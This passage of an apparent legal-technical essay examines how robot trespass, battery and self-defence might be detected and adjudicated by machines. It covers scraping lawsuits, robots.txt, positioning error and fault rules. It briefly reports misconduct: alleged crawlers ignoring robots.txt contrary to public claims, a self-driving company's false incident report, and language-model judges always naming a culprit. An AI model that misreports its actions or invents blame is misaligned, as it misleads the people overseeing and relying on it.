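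Her remand order decided only which court would hear the dispute. Parts of it read as if Reddit had already proved its case, but those passages rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. In state court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, which argues that a claim fails in law even if its alleged facts are true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). He gave no sign of how he would rule, Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, and he does not appear to have ruled by early December.

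If the trespass claim survives, Hamidi will govern it, because Reddit is suing under California law. Reddit alleges more than 100,000 unauthorised requests and significant costs in server capacity, according to the National Law Review. That figure appears to be a total, whereas eBay complained of about that many requests every day in 1999. Besides the number of requests, Reddit will probably need evidence of what they did to its servers.

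*Amazon v. Perplexity* is often discussed alongside the Reddit case, but Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, not for trespass. The federal act was written to combat hacking, and violating it can be a crime. To sue under the part Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

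Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and it complained again afterwards. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts, but the appeals court suspended the order before it took lasting effect.

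On 4 August, that court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. He also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and noted that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

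The opinion expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A trespass claim would avoid the problem of criminal liability, but Amazon might find harm harder to prove. Amazon's employees spent hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and the district judge had counted that time toward the $5,000 loss. Under Hamidi, that kind of expense is not an injury to the computers. The case has gone back to the district court, and Amazon told Engadget that it was considering its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

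The ruling also raises the question of whether the law should treat automated requests as a visit by the user or by the software company. A court can't determine this from a server log showing that the requests arrived. The question doesn't arise in Szabo's contest because robots are the only legal persons there.

Other website owners now rely on a federal copyright law against circumvention, which is the evasion of technical measures that control access to protected works. In another 2026 case, a court allowed Reddit to pursue a circumvention claim against Perplexity, partly because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had run the queries itself (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Mealey's *Judge* (2026) adds that the New York judge dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaced them. Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about the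 same two kinds of claim against Anthropic. A California judge also let video creators sue ByteDance for allegedly circumventing some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Bellia's prediction seems right in this respect, since owners are building technical barriers and suing the companies that get around them.

### Is robots.txt a boundary?

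Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should stay out of. It can give different instructions to different crawlers by name. The file is more like a "keep out" sign than a fence, because a crawler can ignore it.

A robots.txt file gives a machine better notice than most signs do, because a crawler can read it in a fraction of a second and its instructions are usually precise. If the server's log shows that a crawler fetched the file and then requested a forbidden page, the owner has good evidence that the crawler's operator had notice. That would arguably satisfy Bellia's requirement of actual notice, and it is close to what Szabo wanted from a marked boundary.

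Robots.txt has a smaller role in the cases. eBay used it, but also negotiated with Bidder's Edge, wrote to it and blocked its IP addresses, so the decision does not establish that the file would have been enough by itself. In its unfair-competition claim against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company publicly said it honoured robots.txt while its bots ignored Reddit's file. That public statement would be misleading even if robots.txt had no legal force.

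A basic robots.txt file is also a poor way to describe some of the limits site owners care about, because it only names crawlers and locations. At a hearing in March 2026, Rijo reports, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's user agreement lets bots onto the site but does not let them scrape it. That limit depends on what a bot does with a page. Robots.txt also relies on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centred on identification, because Perplexity's Comet browser did not send the label that would have let Amazon detect and block the AI agent.

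In California, robots.txt can help prove that a crawler's operator knew the crawler was unwelcome, but since Intel v. Hamidi a trespass claim also requires harm to the computer. An operator whose crawler reads the file, ignores it and slowly copies a few hundred pages may break a contract or infringe copyright, but probably doesn't commit trespass.

### Robots on an asteroid

If a mining robot crossed an asteroid, there may be no landowner to sue for trespass. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Title to land normally depends on a state that recognises it, and a state that cannot own an asteroid has difficulty granting part of one to a company.

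Gregory Nemitz registered a private claim to the asteroid Eros. When NASA landed a spacecraft there in 2001, he billed the agency $20 for parking. NASA refused to pay, and he sued. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case in 2004 because he had no property right in the asteroid. Nobody disputed the landing, so better sensor data would not have changed the outcome.

A mining company whose robots are already digging in a crater might have a better argument, because it could say that it possesses the crater. Trespass to land protects possession, and the possessor doesn't always need good title. In *Graham v Peat* (1801), an English court let a man whose lease was void sue a stranger who had come onto the land. But the Outer Space Treaty rules out appropriation by occupation as well as by formal claim. Some lawyers argue that this binds only nations, but the treaty also requires nations to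 authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

Rights to movable property are more secure. Under the treaty, people keep ownership of the objects they launch, and a 2015 US law lets American citizens own the asteroid resources they extract. If a rival's robot knocks over a drill or takes ore, the owner might therefore have a claim for trespass to chattels or conversion, if a court would hear it. But if the robot parks on the richest unmined patch and damages nothing, the drill's owner has no obvious claim in tort.

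Mining companies could fill this gap by contract, agreeing on coordinates and promising to keep their robots out of one another's zones, though the contract would bind only the companies that signed it. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, already provide for temporary "safety zones" around space operations, where countries notify one another and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A robot could store the coordinates of such a zone as easily as those of a back yard.

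## How could a machine detect a boundary crossing, a touch or a threat?

A robot can store the edge of a safety zone or a back yard exactly, but it can only estimate where another machine is. A program that detects trespass therefore needs an allowance for error as well as a boundary. In the Unenumerated post, Szabo suggested sensors for each tort but no margins, time limits or other thresholds. The table gives one possible set of thresholds and leaves out every defence except permission.

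| Tort | Inputs | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Map of the region; the visitor's position, heading and outline; current permissions | Part of the visitor is inside by more than the margin, for longer than a minimum time, without permission | Who crossed, when, where and how far |
| Battery | Contact sensors; both machines' movements just before contact; both logs of motor commands | Contact above a minimum force, and one machine's own motors drove it into the other | Time and force of the contact, and which machine moved into which |
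| Trespass to chattels and conversion | A tag on the object; a register of owners; current permissions; movements of nearby machines | The object moves more than a set distance without its owner's authority | Which object moved, how far and for how long, and which machine travelled with it |
| Assault | Both machines' positions and speeds | Predicted time to contact falls below a limit | Which machine was approaching, and the shortest predicted time |

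Each output is a finding of fact, which a court or an automatic referee would still have to combine with any defences.

The boundary test needs the visiting robot's outline because a positioning tag locates only one point on the robot's body, and an edge or an arm usually crosses first. The minimum time filters out momentary errors. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), on software that monitors autonomous aircraft, includes the recorded path of a drone that briefly left its permitted area several times. Bad position estimates could explain those crossings. A minimum time would filter them out, but it would also filter out a real intrusion that was just as brief.

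### How many accusations would be wrong?

Suppose a robot owns a marked bay, and 1,000 lawful visitors a day stop exactly at the line. A detection system measures each visitor's position once. Its measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true position, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Five other robots trespass each day, and the system detects all five.

With a margin of 10 cm, the system flags a lawful visitor when the error towards the bay exceeds two standard deviations. This happens about 2.3% of the time, or to about 23 lawful visitors a day. Only five of the roughly 28 daily flags are correct, about 18%, even though the system clears nearly 98% of lawful visitors. Lawful visitors outnumber trespassers by 200 to one, so even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

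A margin of 15 cm, or three standard deviations, reduces false accusations to about 1.4 a day and makes about 79% of accusations correct, but the system then misses shallow crossings. The table's figures for the share of correct accusations hold only if all five real trespasses go deep enough to be detected. The last two columns show how likely detection is for crossings of two depths.

| Margin | False accusations a day | Share of accusations that are right | Chance of detecting a 10 cm crossing | Chance of detecting a 20 cm crossing |
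|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 23 | 18% | 50% | 98% |
| 15 cm | 1.4 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| 20 cm | 0.03 | 99% | 2% | 50% |

A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. At 18%, an accusation from this system would fall well short of that standard without other evidence.

Under the common law, crossing a boundary by a few centimetres is enough for trespass to land. If a machine's code ignores crossings within a set margin, the owner can't protect that strip from the neighbours. A 15 cm strip around the inside edge covers about 6% of a square plot with 10 m sides, but 28% of a square charging bay with 2 m sides. Programmers could instead make their robots stop well short of the line, which would reduce false accusations but deprive lawful visitors of a strip on their own side.

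The figures are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the system took ten independent readings of each visitor and flagged anyone who exceeded a 10 cm margin even once, it would flag about 206 lawful visitors a day. If it took two readings and required both to exceed the margin, it would flag about one every two days. Real errors are seldom independent, though, because a crate that blocks a signal now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. A constant error is worse. If the stored line is 5 cm too close to the visitors, a 15 cm margin performs like a 10 cm one, and the system again makes 23 false accusations.

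### How accurate are real positions?

An error of five centimetres is optimistic but not unrealistic for ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance from the travel time of very short pulses. *Position estimation based on UWB swarm optimization and comparison against traditional trilateration* (2025) cites earlier work that reduced the random error in these distances to around 5 cm after calibration. A position calculated from several distances can be less accurate than any one of them.

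The assumption of normal errors is less well supported. Schwarzbach and Jung (2025), in *Evaluation of Grid-based Uncertainty Propagation for Collaborative Self-Calibration in Indoor Positioning Systems*, placed 12 ultra-wideband radios around an industrial hall in Germany and compared about 132,000 measured distances with surveyed ones. Where the radios had a clear line of sight, the median error was 21 cm. Equipment or parts of the building blocked the path for 24% of the measurements, and a quarter of those were wrong by more than 3.79 m. Three quarters of the clear-path errors were under 30 cm, but the reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 1.26 m, so a few errors must have been very large. This does not fit the paper's description of the clear-path errors as near-normal.

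Even rare errors of that size can make most accusations in the worked example false. Suppose a blocked signal produces an error larger than the margin for one lawful visitor in 100, and half of those errors point into the bay. That adds five false accusations a day and lowers the share of correct accusations at a 15 cm margin from 79% to 44%.

Better software can correct many of these errors by combining radio distances with other sensors. Raab, Delama and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Ready UWB Localization for Industrial Ground Robots with Automatic Anchor Calibration*, combined ultra-wideband radio with wheel measurements on a commercial warehouse robot and measured the error against the robot's laser-based positions. The error never exceeded 13.1 cm on an indoor run, but on a route that included outdoor sections it averaged 17.5 cm and reached 55.5 cm. A 15 cm margin would have covered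 the error in the tag's position throughout the indoor run, but not the average error on the longer route. The robot's heading was also wrong by up to 4.8 degrees indoors, which could shift the estimated position of a corner 1 m from the tag by another 8 cm.

Satellite positioning is much coarser. A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, and American regulators plan to let some radio transmitters rely on geofences to stay out of protected areas. To test how well this might work, Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 15,000 phone readings for *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*. The phones report the radius of a circle that should contain the true position 68% of the time. On one university campus, the median radius was 8.4 m right beside a building and about 4 m on a path about 15 m away from it. Inside a high-rise hotel in Las Vegas,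 the medians ran from about 29 m to 48 m, depending on the phone. Specialised receivers can do better, but *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026) found that satellite positioning could not measure the distance between a robot and a pedestrian to within a metre, even in an open field. Satellite positioning is accurate enough for the edge of a large mining zone but far too coarse for a charging bay.

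Palathinkal and colleagues recommend basing decisions on the accuracy a device reports at the time instead of a fixed figure from a laboratory. A boundary test could widen its margin whenever the reported accuracy gets worse. But devices can underestimate their errors. On the route with outdoor sections, Raab and colleagues measured errors roughly six times as large as the software's uncertainty estimate implied.

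Aviation engineers use a stricter method, which *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) recommends where liability is at stake, because rare large errors matter most there. They set an alert limit, the largest error they can tolerate, and calculate a protection level, a bound that the true error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system should not be relied on. A trespass program could likewise return "no finding" when the position is too uncertain, so that it doesn't find or rule out a trespass because of a bad signal.

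None of this protects against deliberate deception, such as an attacker broadcasting false satellite signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) describes a way to detect these attacks by comparing the position calculated from satellite signals with other evidence, such as data from the device's motion sensors. Setting the detector to miss fewer attacks also makes it raise more false alarms.

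Szabo's laser beams avoid some of these problems, since a broken beam marks a crossing without anyone calculating a position. A beam doesn't identify what broke it, but a camera or a radio tag could, and would need only enough accuracy to tell one nearby robot from another.

### Which machine moved into the other?

Detecting contact is the easier part of the battery test. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) reports that motion sensors on a robot registered contacts within 3 to 39 milliseconds. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) reports locating a touch on a robot's leg to within a few millimetres by measuring forces at the joints and base. *UniTac* (2025) located touches on a four-legged Spot robot without any touch sensors, with an average error of 7.2 cm.

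Tests for contact also need thresholds. In *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* (2026), accelerometers on a train detected 90% of real laboratory impacts with no false positives. The engineers got this result by penalising false alarms much more heavily than missed impacts when they set the threshold. A contest organiser would do the same if wrongful accusations worried them more than unpunished contact.

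A machine needs movement data to work out who hit whom, and researchers who test self-driving software in simulation already have rules for doing this. Most of these rules derive from nuPlan, a benchmark that penalises driving software only for collisions it could be responsible for, as described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a version with numerical thresholds. A car moving at less than 0.1 m/s counts as stationary and is not at fault. A moving car is at fault if it touches a stationary one, or if it closes at more than 0.5 m/s on a vehicle within a 60-degree cone ahead of it. For contact from behind or from the side, the car is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

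This rule is simple enough for Szabo's Lego robots, but other researchers have chosen different numbers and exceptions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) sets the limit for a stationary car at 0.05 m/s, so a car creeping forward at 0.07 m/s is stationary under one rule and moving under the other. It also adds side-on contact with a pedestrian or cyclist to the faults of a moving car. The rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* goes further and puts the car at fault in every contact with such road users, which contradicts its own exemption for stationary cars if a cyclist rides into a parked one. The written description gives no order of priority. (RoboCup, the robot football competition, has a collision formula of its own, which a later section covers.)

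The rule also gives the wrong result for the Phoenix robotaxis. The first taxi was moving when it touched the stationary second taxi, so the rule would put the first at fault even though another vehicle had pushed it. That is why the battery test in the table also requires a log of motor commands.

Fault is harder to judge when both machines are moving. The program can calculate how much each one contributed to the closing speed, but a fast robot in its own lane may have done nothing wrong when a slow one turns across its path. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes a measure of how much each of two moving agents contributes to resolving or worsening a predicted conflict. The measure covers only causal responsibility, and the paper acknowledges that the concept of responsibility is ambiguous.

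A correct answer about movement does not establish that the contact was unlawful, as the shoulder-tapping cases showed. Similarly, *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) separates detecting a contact from classifying it as intentional or accidental.

### Movable property and threats

Szabo left movable property "TBD", and a simple test using a location tag shows why. The tag can show that a toolbox has moved 5 m, but not who moved it. The program has to find a robot whose path matches the toolbox's, which is easy in an empty yard but difficult when several robots are working around the same bench. A thief can also remove the tag. Satellite positioning could show that a tagged drill has left the site, but not that a neighbour has picked it up and put it down again.

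How long an object is away from its owner could help distinguish trespass to chattels from conversion, as with the hat taken by mistake, but the contest organisers would have to choose the cut-off. To follow American law, they would also need a test for harm in trespass to chattels, such as damage or lost working time.

For assault, the usual calculation is time to collision, which is the gap between two machines divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot 2 m away that approaches at 1 m/s is 2 seconds from contact. The limit could be two seconds, which is about what Chief Justice Tindal had in mind in Stephens v Myers. The calculation also gets less reliable near that point. *HERMES* (2026), on predicting conflicts at junctions, cites a study in which performance deteriorated beyond about two seconds.

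Time to collision assumes that both machines keep their present course and speed. *HERMES* points out that the measure can therefore raise a false alarm when one of them is already taking evasive action, and miss a danger that has not yet affected their movement. Time to collision can also be the same for unequal threats. A robot 1 m away at 1 m/s and another 4 m away at 4 m/s are both one second from contact, but the second must brake four times as hard to avoid it. A program could also calculate the required braking, as formulas for safe following distance do.

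Engineers designed most of these calculations for warnings, and a threshold that works well for warnings can be far too unreliable for accusations. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) simulated 232 pedestrians at a junction. The distance threshold its developers judged best detected 95.8% of the true dangers, with a false-positive rate of 34.5%. That rate may be acceptable for warnings, since an unnecessary one does a pedestrian little harm. But if a machine made accusations at the same rates, and faced 1,000 harmless approaches and five real threats, fewer than 2% of its accusations would be correct.

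### What the sensors leave out

A robot's motor log can show that it drove itself across a boundary without showing why. If somebody hacked the robot, the log may contain an ordinary command to move forward. If the robot's map was wrong, its record will place it on permitted ground, while the yard owner's record places it inside the yard. More position readings would not reveal which map is right, because that depends on a deed or a survey. The mistake could matter under Szabo's definition of trespass, though not under ordinary law.

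*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses the reliability of robots' records. Engineers usually keep robot logs for debugging, and nobody can use them to prove who wrote each entry, what order the entries came in, or that none are missing. In the *Audita* system, each machine signs its messages with a secret digital key and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system then seals the messages into a shared record, so that anyone can detect a later change. Deleting a message leaves a visible gap linked to the machine that sent it, so a robot's owner can't be cleared of blame by destroying evidence.

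A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true. A robot with a bad map will sign messages that give the wrong position, and messages signed with a stolen key will appear to come from the key's owner. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key and that machines influence one another only through recorded messages. Their system therefore cannot detect a shove or an unrecorded instruction unless some machine reports it.

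They also tested 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was to blame. Their system identified no culprit in any of them, whereas language models acting as judges named one every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The models were open ones from 2024, so current models may do better. The system's perfect score should also be discounted somewhat, because the benchmark's correct answers came from the same theory of causation that the system uses. Still, an automatic referee needs to be able to return no culprit, and somebody should test whether it ever does.

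### Can the robot's log prove fault?

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, is more optimistic about logs. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident. In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The passer-by could not show what had gone wrong inside, but the judges held that barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

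Casey argues that a court can apply ordinary tort law to a self-driving car without examining its software. Many scholars had feared that the law would fail because no court could find the faulty line among millions of lines of code. But the car has to sense its surroundings to drive, so it records an accident in far more detail than a human witness could. Investigators first check that record for carelessness by the people involved. If they find none, they can infer that the car was at fault, and its maker has to produce evidence to the contrary.

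His evidence comes from California, where companies reported 86 accidents involving cars in autonomous mode between 2014 and September 2018. Fault was allocated in every case, and the car was at fault in only two. No court had formally applied *res ipsa loquitur* to any of them. The numbers are encouraging but a weak test of his argument. The companies filed the reports themselves, and his examples include human drivers rear-ending a car at a stop sign or a red light, where fault would have been fairly clear without a log.

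A harder case arose in December 2017, when a self-driving car operated by Cruise, part of General Motors, began to change lanes in San Francisco, then turned back and hit a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist, who sued. A log could establish when the car turned back and how fast the motorcycle was going, but not whether a rider is allowed to enter a gap that a car has only half left.

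Casey's rule works quite well when logs are missing. If an accident suggests carelessness and the maker produces no record, the inference against the maker stands, so losing the log doesn't help the maker. The rule is less useful when the circumstances suggest nothing in particular. If a machine crosses a boundary silently at night and the log is missing, a landowner without sensors has no event from which to infer anything.

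Faulty logs are dangerous because they look like reliable evidence. If two robots downloaded the same wrong map, their logs will match, and a court might mistake this for independent confirmation. A fixed camera or a survey would be a better check than a third robot with the same map.

Casey argues that makers have every reason to keep careful records, since most recordings will clear them. That is plausible before an accident, but afterwards the maker knows whether a recording helps its case and can choose what to disclose. In October 2023, for example, a Cruise self-driving car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The car's video had recorded what happened, so the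 weakness lay in letting the company decide what to report. A shared record like Du and Chen's would make selective disclosure harder, provided the machine sealed its data before anyone at the company saw it.

Casey gives the least attention to the case Szabo cared about most, an accident between robots in which the evidence doesn't show which one was at fault. He doubts there would be many such accidents and expects manufacturers and insurers to settle them among themselves. But in a contest between machine peers, jostling could produce them continually. Casey's rule puts the burden on a well-resourced manufacturer when an injured person lacks evidence. When two robots have equal resources and conflicting logs, a court has no similar reason to favour either one.

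## How could consent, self-defence and legal authority be encoded?

A robot that enters a neighbour's bay with permission commits no trespass, although it breaks the same laser beam as an intruder would. An automatic referee needs more than the sensor reading to apply a defence. It might need a stored permission, a record of earlier events, or an order from somebody with authority.

Szabo listed consent, self-defence and other legal authorisation as defences. The common law also recognises necessity, which lets someone enter land or use another's property to escape a serious danger. Szabo didn't list it separately, though it could fit under legal authorisation. The table gives a rough rating of how far a program could check each defence.

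| Defence | What a program can check | What somebody still has to decide | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Signature, place, time, cancellation | Whether the visitor kept to the agreed purpose | High |
| Implied consent | Whether contact stayed within published limits, if there are any | What is acceptable where nobody has published limits | Low |
| Self-defence and defence of property | Time to contact, warnings, force used, order of events | Whether a gentler response would have worked, and whether the harm was proportionate | Medium |
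| Necessity | The danger, how long it lasted, the damage done | Whether there was a reasonable alternative | Low for the excuse, higher for the compensation |
| Legal authority | Signature, certificate, expiry, approved equipment | Whether the issuer had the power, and whether the facts justified using it | High in a contest, medium outside one |

### Consent

The Unenumerated post suggests a smart contract for express consent. This could be a short message, signed with the owner's secret digital key, that specifies the visitor, the region, the purpose and the expiry time. The referee checks the signature, then compares the visitor's recorded positions and times with the terms, without having to infer what anyone was thinking. Because a visitor could present the message with almost no effort, it is reasonable to put the burden of proving permission on the visitor.

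A robot's purpose is harder to check than its path or timing. Suppose a robot with permission to deliver a crate to the back of a bay photographs every shelf on the way. Its path and timing still fit the permission. The owner could replace the purpose with conditions that sensors can check, such as a fixed route or a ban on cameras, but a robot may need its camera to steer. Reddit's ban on scraping has the same difficulty.

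If an owner cancels a permission while the visitor is in the middle of the zone, the visitor becomes a trespasser at once unless the code gives it time to leave. An old English case, Miller v Fandrye, is a precedent for allowing that time. As the Supreme Court of Vermont retold it in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a man used a little dog to chase sheep off his land, and the dog kept chasing them after they had left. He was not liable, because he had done his best to call it back and nobody can withdraw a dog in an instant. For a robot, a programmer can calculate the minimum time needed. A robot that is 5 m from the nearest exit and travels at 1 m/s needs at least five seconds, plus time to receive the message and turn round.

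Szabo left implied consent largely open. Among people it depends on convention, as with ordinary jostling, but robots have no conventions until somebody writes them. The owner of a corridor could broadcast that any robot entering it accepts contact below a certain force and speed. A program could easily check those limits, but only because the owner has replaced implied consent with express consent on standard terms. A robot that has to use the corridor has little say over the terms, which cover only what their author thought of. A robot that parks at a shared charging point with its socket open has probably agreed to let the charger's arm plug in a cable, but it is less clear that it has agreed to let the next robot in the queue push it aside once its battery is full.

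### Self-defence and defence of property

Self-defence requires a threat, a need for force, and a response in proportion to the threat. A program could detect the threat the same way it would detect an assault, from the predicted time to contact.

The program could decide whether force was needed by searching for a movement that would have taken the defender out of the way. But if any available escape path rules out self-defence, an aggressive robot can clear a corridor by driving at everyone in it. The contest organisers would have to decide when a robot must give way, and they would have no settled rule to copy, because American states differ on when a person must retreat before using deadly force.

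The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone* quotes a more precise rule for defending land from the second Restatement. A landowner may use reasonable, non-deadly force against an intruder if he reasonably believes that nothing less will end the intrusion. He should first ask the intruder to leave, unless he reasonably believes that asking would be useless or too slow to prevent substantial harm. A log can record whether the owner sent a request and how long it waited. Under a separate rule for force that damages objects, the harm done must not be unreasonable compared with the harm threatened.

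A robot's legal status determines which of these rules protect it. In Szabo's contest, robots are legal persons, but human courts treat them as property. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) examine what a person may do to a robot under existing American law in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*. They explain in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones* that a person who reasonably fears harm from a robot may take proportionate countermeasures, which can go further than the law would allow against a human because the robot is only property.

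When the robot threatens only property, they treat reasonableness largely as a cost-benefit calculation. In general, the defender must not cause more expected harm than the property is worth. Suppose a robot is about to smash a $2,000 instrument. Pushing the robot away will do $300 of damage, with a 1% chance of toppling the robot onto somebody else's $20,000 machine. The expected harm is $500 ($300 plus 1% of $20,000), so the push is reasonable, but it would not be if the instrument were worth only $400.

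The arithmetic is easy, but the defender may not know what the other robot is worth. Froomkin and Colangelo point out that if courts went by apparent value, designers would have a reason to make robots look expensive. Froomkin made the same point in an interview, GE's *Robot Law Preventing Serious and Subtle Threats*, saying that people have less right to damage a fancier-looking drone. A contest could require owners to declare each robot's value in advance, but they would exaggerate unless the declared value also determined a charge such as the entry fee.

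Courts don't always ask for the location data that Szabo's scheme depends on. In Joe v McBay, a 2015 small-claims case in California, a man had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone. The two sides disagreed, partly over GPS data, about whose land the drone was above. The court held that the shooting was unreasonable wherever the drone had been. In *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015), Froomkin argued that the location did matter. He thought the shooter should have to pay if the drone was not over the shooter's land. If it was trespassing, liability would depend on what the shooter reasonably thought it was doing and on the danger to other people. On this view, GPS data could settle some cases against the shooter, but could not by itself justify a shot.

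*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is a precedent for machines that defend property. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. In June 1967 they wired a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door that July, and the gun shot him in the leg. He spent 40 days in hospital. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. The court relied on a rule from the first Restatement that a landowner may not do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person, and Briney could not lawfully have shot a thief to protect some fruit jars.

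According to the same passage, giving notice of such a device does not make it lawful. Szabo's markings and warnings may provide better evidence of a trespass, but they therefore don't increase the force an owner may use against it.

The Brineys' gun worked like a very simple trespass program, with one sensor and one response, and could not recognise a lawful visitor. The court cited a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shop. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) invites comparison with a security robot, which can warn an intruder, wait and limit its force. Under the Katko rule, the robot may use only the force its owner could use if present, which gives its programmer a usable limit. A robot guarding an empty building protects only property, including itself, so it may not use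 force likely to kill or seriously injure a human thief. In a contest with only robots, that reason for the limit would not apply, and the organisers could set a different one.

### What can the other robot do?

A defender has to judge a threat before knowing how it will turn out. Froomkin and Colangelo identify seven problems in the law on self-defence against robots, most of which come from uncertainty. An ordinary person can't tell what an unfamiliar robot can do, so people will sometimes destroy harmless ones, and courts will tend to excuse them because the mistake was reasonable. People may also be unsure how high their property extends, and so whether a drone above it is trespassing.

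Privacy is the hardest case. A person who sees a drone outside a bedroom window doesn't know whether it is recording or what its operator will do with the pictures, and the drone will be gone before a court could act. Froomkin and Colangelo therefore argue for a broad right to defend privacy by force, as long as the risk to bystanders is small. They accept that this may excuse people who attack drones that were not spying on anyone. Because that would be a considerable burden on owners of harmless drones, Froomkin and Colangelo's proposals concentrate on giving people better information.

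Froomkin and Colangelo would ban armed robots entirely, so that people would have less reason to fear other robots. Mobile robots would carry lights, markings that indicated their capabilities, and an identification number recorded in a public registry. Drones would also carry a radio chip with the longest practical range. If a robot declared itself harmless in a standard form, attacking it in self-defence would be presumptively unreasonable. They acknowledge that even a few liars could undermine this system, so they propose penalties for false declarations similar to those for falsifying a car's licence plate.

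American regulators have since adopted something like the identification number but not the declaration. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the add-on Remote ID module for drones broadcasts a serial number, the drone's position, altitude and speed, its take-off point and the time. The police can get the owner's identity from the FAA. The broadcast does not include whether the drone has a camera, which the person at the bedroom window most wants to know. The weapons ban has not come about either. In June, Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, was still calling for basic rules on armed police drones and robots.

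Machine peers could make better use of a declaration than people can. If each robot broadcast its mass, top speed and stopping distance, another robot could use those figures directly when testing for a threat. Contest organisers could inspect every robot beforehand and sign its declaration, but nobody can do that for every machine that passes on a public pavement.

### Where does the record start?

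In May 2007 Szabo published an essay about force on Unenumerated. It takes up the question of how to distinguish a wrong from a lawful response to one, which the robot post had put off, though the essay isn't about robots. Szabo wrote that a response to force, seen in isolation, is "often indistinguishable from the initiation of force". His example is the gunfight in an old Western, where the hero waits until the villain reaches for his gun, then draws faster and shoots first. Somebody who walked into the cinema at that moment would reasonably take the hero for a murderer.

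A log can mislead a referee in the same way. Suppose robot A enters robot B's marked zone and the combined record reads as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A drives into B's zone; no permission is on file |
| 2 s | B sends a warning to leave, and A's log shows that it arrived |
| 10 s | A has stopped inside the zone; B drives into A and pushes it gently towards the boundary |
| 11 s | A drives forward and pushes B back with equal force |

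On the full record, A trespassed. B asked it to leave, waited eight seconds and used moderate force, so B can rely on defence of property. A's push was a battery because A had no right to resist lawful force.

If the record instead starts at 10 seconds and contains only contacts and motor commands, its first event is B driving itself into A, which is stationary. That meets the test for battery. A pushes B a second later with no more force than B used, so the push looks like self-defence. The verdict reverses, even though every remaining entry is true and the referee has applied the same rules.

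With the map added, the referee can see that A was inside B's zone at the time of the push, but not that B had warned A. B could lose because it would appear to have used force without warning A first.

Szabo suggested that the main rules of the common law come down to not initiating force or fraud. To apply this here, a program has to count the boundary crossing as the first move. B touched A first, so a program that simply blamed whichever robot made contact first would be wrong even with the full record. Szabo warned against deducing the law from his summary, which he called "lossy", a computing term for compression that throws away detail.

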